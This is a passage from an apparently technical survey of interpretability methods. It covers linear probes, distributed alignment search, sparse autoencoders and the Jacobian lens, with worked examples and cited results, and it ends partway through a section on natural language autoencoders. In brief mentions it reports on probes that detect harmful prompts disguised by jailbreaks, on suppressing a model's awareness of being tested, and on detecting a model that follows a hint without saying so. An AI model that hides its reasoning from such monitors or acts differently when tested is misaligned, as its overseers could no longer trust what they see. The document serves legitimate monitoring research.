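Here Σ is the within-group covariance, a table of how the coordinates vary together among examples with the same label. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions in which examples in the same group differ a lot. In the cat example, texts in both groups vary in happiness, so the discriminant puts less weight on the direction for "happy".

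Real activations often have more dimensions than there are examples, and then Σ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore used

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives the direction of the difference of means, and a smaller one takes more account of the variation. Suppose half the texts in each group are happy, which makes the variance of happiness 0.25. With λ also at 0.25, the result points along (1, −0.29). As λ approaches zero, it approaches (1, −0.75), the probe that reads "cat" without interference from "happy".

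### Distributed alignment search

Labels record only whether an input has a concept. A researcher who can also predict how the concept should affect the network's output can use that prediction to find the representation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search for this purpose.

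The method runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source. It rotates both activations, replaces some of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, rotates the result back and lets the network finish. The new activation is

a′ = Rᵀ[(I − Π)·R·a_base + Π·R·a_source],

where R is the rotation and Π keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. Gradient descent adjusts R, but not the network, until the output after a swap matches the prediction. The researchers then report the share of swaps that have the predicted effect.

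Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for a rotation with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden neurons have the values

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. When both inputs are true, the sum is 1.88, so the answer is right. Now take a base in which only q is true and a source in which both are true. If the first neuron represented p, copying its value from the source should change the answer to "true". The copied value is 0.60, the second neuron stays at 0.94, and their sum is only 1.54, so the answer is still "false". Rotating the activation by 20 degrees recovers p and q as separate coordinates. Swapping the coordinate for p then gives the right answer.

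In a larger experiment, a network classified two pairs of objects as alike if the objects matched within both pairs or within neither. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) counted as alike, but (A, B, C, C) did not. The hypothesis was that the network first computed whether each pair matched. In the first layer, the best learned rotation produced the predicted effect in 100% of the swaps used for training, while a search through groups of neurons reached only 60%.

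The swaps can succeed even when researchers have misidentified what the subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues studied BERT, an older language model, on pairs of sentences that differed by one word. One subspace seemed to represent whether the first word implied the second, as "taxi" implies "car", and swapping it worked every time. But when they fitted another rotation inside that subspace, the subspace split almost perfectly into one part for each word. It stored the two words, not the relation between them. The same check on the object-matching network found no such parts, which is good evidence that the network did represent whether a pair matched.

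A powerful search can also find patterns that training did not put there. In small random networks, no rotation raised the success rate above chance, but the success rate did rise when the hidden layer was vastly wider than the input. Results from wide layers therefore need a comparison with an untrained network, as well as a test on new pairs of inputs. The researchers had to choose the size of each subspace by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version that learns the size together with the rotation.

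### Reading a feature and writing it

The vector that best detects a feature may be a poor one to add when someone wants more of that feature. If "cat" has strength a and "happy" has strength b, projecting the activation on (1, 0) returns a + 0.6b, while the probe (1, −0.75) returns a alone. But since

(1, −0.75) ≈ 1.56 × (1, 0) − 0.94 × (0.6, 0.8),

adding this vector raises "cat" by about 1.56 and lowers "happy" by about 0.94. The vector (1, 0) would have raised "cat" by exactly 1 and left "happy" alone.

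Distributed alignment search reads and writes along the same axes, because a rotation keeps them at right angles. It therefore can't handle this example exactly. If the base is happy but has no cat, and the source has a cat but isn't happy, swapping along (1, 0) gives "cat" a strength of only 0.4. Swapping along the direction of (1, −0.75) gives "cat" the correct strength of 1 but reduces "happy" from 1 to 0.4.

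Sadeghi and Becker measured how the best direction for reading a concept differs from the best direction for steering with it, in three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They tested directions ranging from a probe to the difference of means on two concepts, truthfulness and positive sentiment. To make the steering comparison fair, they adjusted the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was.

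The difference of means wasn't always the best vector to add. For sentiment, a direction partway towards the probe steered 27–56% more strongly. This advantage shrank or disappeared when probing and steering used the same kind of text, so it may have come partly from a mismatch between the two sets of texts.

The same distinction applies when researchers move a direction from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text. A vector to be added goes through the map from the first model to the second. A probe must go through the transpose of the reverse map, so that it gives an activation in the second model the score that the corresponding activation would get in the first. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probes. In 11 of 12 model pairs, the difference of means kept less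 of its steering effect, but nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the researchers' preset criteria.

A probe can also help to find the vector for writing. If z is the probe's score, one estimate of that vector is

s = cov(a, z) / var(z),

which measures how each coordinate of the activation changes, on average, as the score rises. With (1, −0.75) as the probe and no correlation between the two features, the formula returns (1, 0).

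*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) used this idea to learn reading and writing directions together in image classifiers. The method needs labels only to name the pairs after learning them. It groups activations by direction and learns a reading vector w for each group. It then estimates the writing vector s from only the activations that w classifies as having the concept. Leaving out the other activations matters because concepts can exclude one another. An image patch that shows a tree probably doesn't show a car, so across all patches the score for "tree" would also reflect the absence of cars. Training also pushes each reading vector towards a right angle with the other concepts' writing vectors.

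With s scaled so that w·s = 1, setting a concept's strength to t requires the edit

a′ = a + (t − w·a)s.

For a text that is happy and about cats, the activation is (1.6, 0.8). Setting "cat" to zero with this formula gives (0.6, 0.8), which is the activation for "happy" alone.

The method recovered the correct pairs in artificial data with three concepts in eight dimensions. The correct pairs aren't known for real networks, so Doumanoglou and colleagues gradually changed images to increase a reading vector's score and recorded the direction in which the activations moved. In two networks, about 90% of the writing vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with that direction. Unrelated vectors in so many dimensions would have a similarity near zero, so the pairs do belong together, but two vectors with a similarity of 0.7 are still about 45 degrees apart.

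### Black and white, mine and yours

Even a good method can miss a representation if the researchers label the wrong concept. A well-known example is the Othello network, a transformer that saw only lists of moves and learned to predict legal next moves. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that nonlinear probes (small neural networks) could recover the state of the board from the model's activations, but linear probes did poorly. The model seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

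Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same model but labelled each disc as the current player's or the opponent's. These were the accuracies on 1,000 new games, from the worst layer to the best:

| Probe | Labels for each square | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2–75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 63.4–98.7% |
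| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9–99.6% |

Always guessing the most likely state of each square scored 61.8%, so the linear probes for colour had learned little about it.

The reason is that a disc's colour depends on both whose it is and who moves next. Let m be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. The disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1. No weighted sum of m and t has the right sign in all four cases, so a linear probe can't recover the colour from them, but a nonlinear probe can. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the same pattern and explained that "mine" and "yours" are the more natural labels because the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent.

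Nanda and colleagues also added the probes' vectors to the model's activations to change a disc's owner. Measured against the legal moves on the altered board, the model's predictions had an average of 2.72 errors without the added vectors and 0.10 with them. In some models, then, a vector that works for reading a concept can also work well for changing it. The board still didn't explain everything the model did. Late in a game, the model often found the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could recover the whole board.

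### Which layer and which tokens

For most concepts, the middle of a language model is a good place to start. Lee and colleagues cite a study of six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, in which both probing and steering worked best at the 15th of 28 layers. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer about 44% of the way through each model before they began. They later checked ten depths, measuring how often a text with the concept scored higher than one without it. In every model, the chosen layer came within 0.004 of the best one on average.

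The middle layers aren't always best. In Nemotron3-49B, one of six models in the 16-pair study, the direction for being in a test, when read from the last token, worked only in the first few layers and was near chance in most later ones. Testing each layer would reveal such a case, but researchers then need fresh data for the final test, because the best of many layers will look good partly by luck.

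Whether a linear method works at all may depend on the training data, as the earlier contrast between capitals and chief executives suggested. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, fitted a linear map to each factual relation they studied,

o ≈ W·s + b,

from the activation s of the subject in a middle layer to the final activation o from which the model predicts the object. They estimated W and b from eight examples, by calculating how small changes in s affected o. They then used the map to edit subjects and measured how often the model's answer changed to the intended one.

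This success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and objects appeared together in the training data. It averaged above 90% once they had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, whether they reached that count early or late in training made little difference.

A model can have information that a linear search fails to find. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits with the linear map worked only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data. The model must have found the answer in a way that the map didn't capture.

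The choice of token can matter as much as the choice of layer. Researchers often use the last token, because attention can bring information there from the whole text. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) instead examined every token, including the patches that serve as tokens in an image. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens labelled with a concept scored higher for that concept than 98% of tokens from inputs without it. But most images that contained a concept had at least one patch that scored that high.

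Goldberg and colleagues therefore counted a concept as present if any token passed a high threshold. They measured the results by F1, which is 1 when a detector finds every case and raises no false alarms. In Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, this rule scored 0.83 on a set of everyday photographs, while averaging over all tokens scored 0.67 and using only the last token scored 0.36. For emotions in text, the scores were 0.45, 0.28 and 0.21, respectively. Performance got worse when they lowered the threshold to include more than the top 5–10% of the concept's tokens.

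Sadeghi and Becker found the opposite for truthfulness and sentiment. In all three of their models, using the last token's score worked better than taking the highest score over all tokens. The difference may arise because a dog occupies a few patches of a photograph, while the truth of an answer or the tone of a review depends on the whole text, which the model has read only at the last token.

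## Searching without labels with sparse autoencoders

A labelled search can only find concepts that someone thought to label. Even for the Othello board, where a square has only three possible states, researchers first chose the wrong labels. Nobody can list in advance every property of text that a chatbot's network computes, and some of these properties may have no name.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that takes a large collection of unlabelled activations and learns a list of vectors, called latents, from which it can rebuild each activation. People work out afterwards what each latent stands for. If the original network stores its features in superposition, the list needs more latents than the activation has dimensions. Only a few latents may be active at a time, because a collection of text involves a vast number of concepts but any one sentence involves few.

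### Rebuilding an activation

The encoder gives each latent a strength. For an activation a, the strength of latent i is

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·a + cᵢ),

where eᵢ is a learned vector and cᵢ an offset. The decoder then adds up the latents' own vectors dᵢ in proportion to those strengths, together with a constant vector b:

â = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

Training adjusts all of these vectors and offsets, but not the original network, to minimise the average of

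|a − â|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is the sparsity term, which penalizes every active latent, and λ sets its weight. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) explains that the sparsity term includes the length of dᵢ because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the strengths small and the vectors long.

The three directions from the earlier superposition example, 120 degrees apart in a plane, are enough for a worked case. Let them serve as both encoder and decoder vectors, with every offset at zero. If the first feature has strength 1 and the second 0.8, the activation is about (0.6, 0.69). The three scores are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.9, and ReLU sets the last to zero. The decoder returns

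0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−0.5, 0.87) ≈ (0.45, 0.26),

which leaves a squared error of 0.21. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.09 and the loss is 0.30. The table compares this with two other ways to describe the same activation.

| Active latents | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First at 0.6, second at 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| First at 1, second at 0.8 (the true strengths) | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
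| A fourth latent that points along this activation, at 0.92 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Interference makes the encoder's estimates of feature strengths much lower than the true values. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this feature shrinking, or feature vanishing when an estimate falls to zero.

In the last row of the table, the sparsest description uses a latent for the combination of the two features, which is not itself one of the network's features. If the two features often occur together in this proportion, training can push the autoencoder to learn that latent.

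A common variant, the top-k autoencoder, drops the penalty. It keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so researchers choose the number of active latents directly. In the example, k = 2 gives the same result as before, while k = 1 keeps only the first latent and raises the squared error to 0.48.

Training learns the encoder vector eᵢ and the decoder vector dᵢ separately, so a latent can read along one direction and write along another. The earlier "cat" and "happy" features require these directions to differ.

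The latents have no labels after training, so researchers usually have a language model describe each one from example texts and then test the description, much as they do for neurons.

### The region where a latent is active

With a ReLU encoder, a latent is active on the half-space {a : eᵢ·a + cᵢ > 0}. With a top-k encoder, a latent must also score higher than nearly all the others. Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026) show in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that it is therefore active on only part of a half-space, generally a union of patches.

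In the plane with three directions, the first latent's half-plane extends 90 degrees to either side of its direction, but when k is 1, the latent is active only within 60 degrees. An activation 75 degrees away, on the second latent's side, scores 0.26 on the first latent and 0.71 on the second, so only the second is active. Adding a second topic to a text can therefore turn off the latent for the first topic without lowering its score, which makes an inactive top-k latent weak evidence that its concept is absent.

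Both kinds of region can also be too large. Even if a latent separates French from everything else in a collection of text, its half-space will include huge areas that contain no activations from that text. Zhang and colleagues suggest representing a concept by the overlap of several latents' regions, because one latent's region may cover unrelated things. They tested this only on artificial data.

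### Thousands of latents, then millions

In 2023, Anthropic researchers applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model. They obtained more than 4,000 latents, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A rater scored the latents as much more interpretable than the neurons, without knowing which were which.

That model was tiny, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial one. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues showed that it could by training three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. The best-known latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and photographs, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. When Anthropic increased this latent's activation,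 the chatbot brought up the bridge in its answers. Other latents responded to sarcasm, errors in code, and deception.

Templeton and colleagues picked their detailed examples for being easy to interpret, so these examples are weak evidence about the typical latent. They also acknowledged that the list was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether it captured the model's computation.

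### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger autoencoder on the same activations, a broad latent often splits into several narrow ones. A latent for mathematics, for example, may split into latents for algebra and geometry. The narrow latents' regions barely overlap, because overlap would mean more active latents per text. Someone who wants a single region for mathematics then has to find and combine all the pieces.

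Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that such splits aren't reliable. The general latent may remain but fail to activate on cases that a specific latent covers, a failure they call absorption. First letters make a good test because spelling determines which inputs should count as examples.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives an example from a text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. For each opening, the table shows the share of inputs starting that way on which a latent was active.

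| Autoencoder | Latent | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 latents | Starts with "a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 latents | Starts with "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 latents | Starts with "ab" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 latents | Starts with "ap" | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 latents | Starts with "as" | 3% | 0% | 0% | 78% |

Someone who saw the larger autoencoder's general latent fire on "ah" might reasonably label it "starts with a", but that label would be wrong for about three-quarters of the inputs that start with "ab".

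The sparsity term explains the gap. Let g and s be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with a" and "starts with ab". An input that starts with "ab" has both features, so its activation contains g + s. Representing this with two separate latents takes a total strength of 2, while a single latent along g + s takes only about 1.41. Under top-k, the combined latent uses one of the k allowed latents instead of two. The "ab" latent in the table had taken in some of the general direction, as its vector was roughly 0.85 times the "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the "a" direction, with both directions estimated from a much larger autoencoder.

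This matters most when someone uses a general latent as an alarm. If a latent for threats did not activate on blackmail because a more specific latent covered it, the alarm would miss exactly the cases that the autoencoder represents in detail.

### The sparsity setting

Larger autoencoders don't always split concepts more. As Peng and colleagues increased the number of latents from 512 to 131,072, the best single latent for "starts with a" first got worse and then recovered. When they let the smaller autoencoders use as many active latents as the largest ones, 128 instead of 32 or 64, the dip disappeared. In this case, at least, much of the splitting came from allowing too few active latents.

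They also found that about 70% of the vectors in an autoencoder with 4,096 latents had a match in each of five larger autoencoders. That contradicts the common view that larger autoencoders simply replace broad latents with narrower ones. However, they counted two vectors as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. The results also come from two embedding models and may not carry over to the activations of individual tokens inside a chatbot.

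Small lists can mix concepts as well as split them. One of the 4,096 latents responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest autoencoder had separate latents for them.

A limit that is too loose is also a problem. Any three vectors that surround the origin of a plane can reconstruct every point in it, using at most two at a time. If two latents can be active at once, researchers therefore couldn't tell from a perfect reconstruction which directions the network uses. The right limit depends on how many features a typical input has, which researchers hope to learn from the autoencoder.

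Matryoshka autoencoders instead address absorption by training short lists of latents nested inside longer ones. Each short list has to rebuild the activation on its own, so its general latents can't leave specific cases to later latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, thought this small change had made substantial progress against absorption.

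### Latents that never fire, and latents that fire too often

Some latents drop out of use during training. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% were dead in their smallest autoencoder, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents out of 34 million. Later changes to training made dead latents much rarer, even in very large autoencoders.

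Other latents are active on more than a tenth of all tokens and often make no sense to a reader. Smith and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, trace them to sparsity rules that control only the average number of active latents. For example, an autoencoder with 1,000 latents averages 50 active latents per token whether each latent is active on 5% of tokens or 50 latents are active on every token and the rest never are. A rule based on the average treats these cases alike. Adding a penalty on the square of each latent's frequency removed most of the overactive latents and made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

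Overactive latents can also make an interpretability score misleading. Smith and colleagues imagine an autoencoder in which nearly all the latents each detect one particular pair of words, and the few others reconstruct the activations. The average latent would look easy to interpret, but a reader would still understand almost nothing about a given activation. They recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.

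### What the reconstruction leaves out

An autoencoder never rebuilds the activation exactly. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the three autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving out up to 35%. How much this matters depends on how later layers use the missing part. For example, if an activation is (10, 0.5) and the autoencoder returns (10, 0), only about 0.25% of the squared length is lost. But that is all the information the next layer needs if it uses only the second number, and none of it if it doesn't use that number.

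Explaining a high percentage of the variance doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder's latents are right. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

A more informative test is to replace the original activation with its reconstruction and measure what gets worse. One can let the model finish its computation and see how much less accurately it predicts text, or train a probe on the reconstructions. Smith and colleagues trained such a probe for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, to recognise prompts written with harmful intent. They evaluated the probe by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one.

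On prompts similar to the training data, using the reconstruction lowered the probe's score by less than 0.002. On prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks absent from the training data, it lowered the score by 0.048. The probe scored above 0.999 on the original activations for these prompts, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from under 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. The autoencoder had discarded information that the probe needed for unfamiliar prompts, and testing only on familiar prompts would hardly have revealed this. Training the autoencoder further on chat data only reduced the drop to 0.039.

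### DeepMind's test on harmful prompts

The probe on reconstructions was part of a larger experiment in which DeepMind's team tested its prediction that probes on latents would work better on unfamiliar data. An ordinary probe can use any direction in activation space, so it might rely on a pattern peculiar to the training set. A probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to do so.

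To make the task hard, the researchers disguised harmful requests with jailbreaks, and they also turned alarming text into innocent requests, for example by asking only how many words it contained. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and kept some of the disguises for the final test. These were the results:

- The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, including on the new disguises.
- The best single latent couldn't fit even the training data.
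- A combination of about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new ones.

The prediction failed in the setting chosen to favour it. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The researchers couldn't tell why. The model may not use "harmful intent" as a concept, or represent it as a simple combination of concepts it does use, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have no small set of latents for it. The autoencoder may also have missed directions that the model uses. Either explanation counts against the autoencoder as a detector, but only the second would mean that it recovers features poorly.

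The latents did help reveal a flaw in the dataset. In an early version of the experiment, one latent separated the classes very well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences, which also improved the training data for the linear probe. The comparison therefore somewhat understated the autoencoder's usefulness.

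Other groups found similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as telling whether a name belonged to a basketball player, and found that classifiers built on latents rarely beat simple baselines. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that prompting and fine-tuning both steered a model towards a chosen concept better than turning up a latent did. DeepMind's team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

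### Known and unknown concepts

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply that in all these tests, the researcher starts by naming a concept, which the method then has to detect or make the model express. Other methods work well for such tasks. A probe learns from labels that the autoencoder wasn't trained on, and the autoencoder's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation. Asking for a concept in the prompt also works well, because chatbots are trained to follow instructions.

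In the successful applications, the researcher wants to find out which concepts predict an outcome. They might ask what makes people click on a headline, or which themes distinguish one party's speeches in Congress from the other's. The latents provide a long list of candidates, and a statistical test picks out the ones that predict the outcome. In an autoencoder trained on congressional speeches, for example, one latent responded to complaints that Congress was failing to act. The concept may be a familiar one, such as surprise, that the researcher had not guessed would predict clicks.

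The distinction explains the results well, but it doesn't establish that sparse autoencoders are the best tool for discovery. That also requires comparing them with alternatives. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared them on exposing accidental patterns in a dataset, simple methods did about as well. One such method was to read the texts to which an ordinary probe gave the highest scores.

DeepMind's team came to a similar view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends building a labelled dataset once there is something specific to study. The paper also reports that sparse autoencoders did no better than an ordinary steering vector at suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

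The method's faults also matter less for discovery. A latent that fails to activate on some examples of a concept can still lead a researcher to notice the concept, collect more examples and fit a probe. But the lack of a latent for deception would not show that a model has no representation of it, since the feature could be split among other latents or lie in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

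### Transcoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activation at one place in a network, but not how the network got from one activation to the next. A transcoder has the same kind of encoder, decoder and sparsity rule, but it takes one layer's activation and is trained to predict a later one. It usually takes the input to a multi-layer perceptron and predicts that perceptron's output, so its latents replace the perceptron's neurons.

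This lets researchers calculate how latents in different layers affect each other. If an earlier latent has strength f and writes the vector d to the residual stream, it contributes f(d·e) to the score of a later latent that reads along e. This ignores the rescaling between layers and anything that attention or other layers do with d on the way. Anthropic's attribution graphs, including the one that led from Dallas to Austin, depend on sums like this. To build them, Anthropic replaced the perceptrons with the latents of a transcoder, each of which could write to several later layers.

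A crosscoder reads several layers at once and rebuilds all of them from one shared list. The strength of latent i is

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ¹·a¹ + eᵢ²·a² + … + cᵢ),

where the raised numbers refer to layers, and the latent has a separate decoder vector for each layer. In a transformer, a feature can remain in the residual stream through many layers. Separate autoencoders would find it again in each of them, and researchers would have to match up the copies. A crosscoder can represent it once. Researchers can also give a crosscoder the activations of two models, such as one before and after fine-tuning, to see which latents the models share.

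A crosscoder latent defines a half-space in the combined space of all the layers it reads, so one layer's activation may not determine whether the latent is active. Both methods also keep the sparsity rule, which favors a specific latent absorbing a general one. Smith and colleagues thought both were unlikely to transform the field.

### The method in 2026

Several of the original reasons for training a sparse autoencoder have weakened. Neurons, which have no reconstruction error, now look easier to interpret than they did in 2023, and block-sparse featurizers are better suited to features that need several dimensions. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic and expect larger autoencoders with suitable sparsity to recover both broad and narrow features, but they have not yet shown this in a chatbot.

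Researchers still use the method. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* and described a version that works with averages over whole turns of a conversation. The best-supported use is exploration, in which researchers use a latent to form a hypothesis and then test it with another method.

Even then, someone has to interpret the latents. A single token in Claude 3 Sonnet could activate a few hundred of them, each with its own collection of example texts. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says the company has learned a great deal from sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, but that these tools "don't speak for themselves".

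## Reading an activation out in words

In 2026 Anthropic published two methods that describe an activation in words without requiring anyone to interpret latents or label examples of a concept first. The Jacobian lens ranks the tokens in a model's vocabulary by how strongly an activation promotes them, and a natural language autoencoder writes a few short paragraphs about the activation.

### The Jacobian lens

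A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final vector by a matrix W. An older method, the logit lens, applies W to the residual stream at an earlier layer. This assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates, which is a reasonable approximation near the output but a poor one in layers further from it.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) correct for the change of coordinates. They calculate how a small change to the vector h at layer ℓ and token t would change the final vector at t or a later token t′. The result is a table of derivatives called a Jacobian, which they average:

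J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

The average covers all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 texts. To read an activation h, the method multiplies it by J, applies the model's usual rescaling, and multiplies the result by W. Each token's direction v is therefore its row of the matrix W·J, and its score is v·h, apart from the rescaling.

Averaging removes effects that depend on the particular text. Suppose an activation has two numbers. In one text, a small increase in the first number raises the later score for "spider" by 0.9 times the increase, and the same increase in the second raises it by 0.5 times the increase. In another text, the multipliers are 0.7 and −0.5. The average direction is (0.8, 0), so the lens gives the second number no weight, even though it affected the score in both texts. The average keeps a general tendency to produce the word, but it can lose a representation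 that works differently in different contexts.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens gave mostly noise in the first third of the layers and the predicted next token in the last few. In the layers between, it often gave words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's ranking at successively later layers.

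Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens, which learns a map from each layer to the model's final prediction. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens found those steps most often. The tuned lens tended to give the final answer instead, because that is what it is trained to predict.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Derivatives describe small changes, so the researchers also tested large ones. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 has to identify the spider before it can answer. "Spider" ranked high in the middle layers. The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

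If the directions were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (2.3, 0.4) would contain 2 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant". After the swap it would be

0.5 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.7, 1.6).

The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers did. This makes it likely that the model was using the animal to find the number, and less likely that the swap worked only because the "spider" direction contained some of the direction for "8".

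The method works much better for some concepts than others. Swapping one country for another correctly changed the capital, language, continent and so on in 42 of 48 trials, while swapping number words never worked at normal strength. Most failures involved words whose directions were only weakly active before the swap. The model may compute with small numbers in some other way, or represent them along directions that don't match their tokens.

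Gurnee and colleagues then compared the lens with a search that uses labelled examples. They derived a vector for each intermediate concept from differences between average activations, and split it into a part built from at most 25 token directions and the remainder. The token part typically accounted for 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers held the relevant token directions fixed. Most of a vector found from labelled examples can therefore be irrelevant to a particular use of the concept.

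The reverse also happens. Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, although "Spanish" had ranked high in the lens during that task too. The model must have had other information about the language that the swap left intact. Someone looking for the representation of "this text is in Spanish" would have found one that the model uses to answer questions about the language, but missed whatever keeps it writing in Spanish.

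### Beyond single tokens

Each token's direction, together with a threshold, defines a half-space, so the lens supplies one candidate feature representation per token at every layer. Each label is a single token from the vocabulary, so "photosynthesis" appears only as the fragment "phot", and a reader has to notice that "prompt" and "injection" belong together. A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts relate.

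For longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens. They had Claude write passages leading up to each of about 12,700 words without using the word itself, then averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages. They turned the averages into directions with the regularised discriminant formula used for linear probes. Swapping the Tchaikovsky direction for the Beethoven one changed the model's answer for the composer's nationality from Russian to German, but swapping the names' first tokens couldn't do this. The template lens sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose its words in advance.

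The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates – October 2026*, deals with noise in the average. The original method weights all tokens equally, even though some contribute very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens groups each layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. These weights mostly serve to discard clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens also filters out spurious tokens and includes a change from the R-lens. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a published collection of lenses, the R-lens treats certain factors in the network, such as the rescaling between layers, as constants when it calculates derivatives. This gives cleaner readings in early layers.

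Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens. This combined lens is still one linear map per layer, so each token has a single direction at each layer, whatever the context.

Early tests by outsiders have been less encouraging. In an attempted replication on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the lens did worse than the logit lens at every layer tested. On Qwen2.5-7B, a detector built on the lens scored 0.746 at recognising when the model had followed a hint without saying so, against 0.690 for a classifier based on word counts. That gap was smaller than the margin set in advance. Both tests used much smaller models than Anthropic did, so the weak results could be due to the lens itself or to the size of the models.

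### Training a model to describe activations

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. Both start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that supplies the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them together in a loop:

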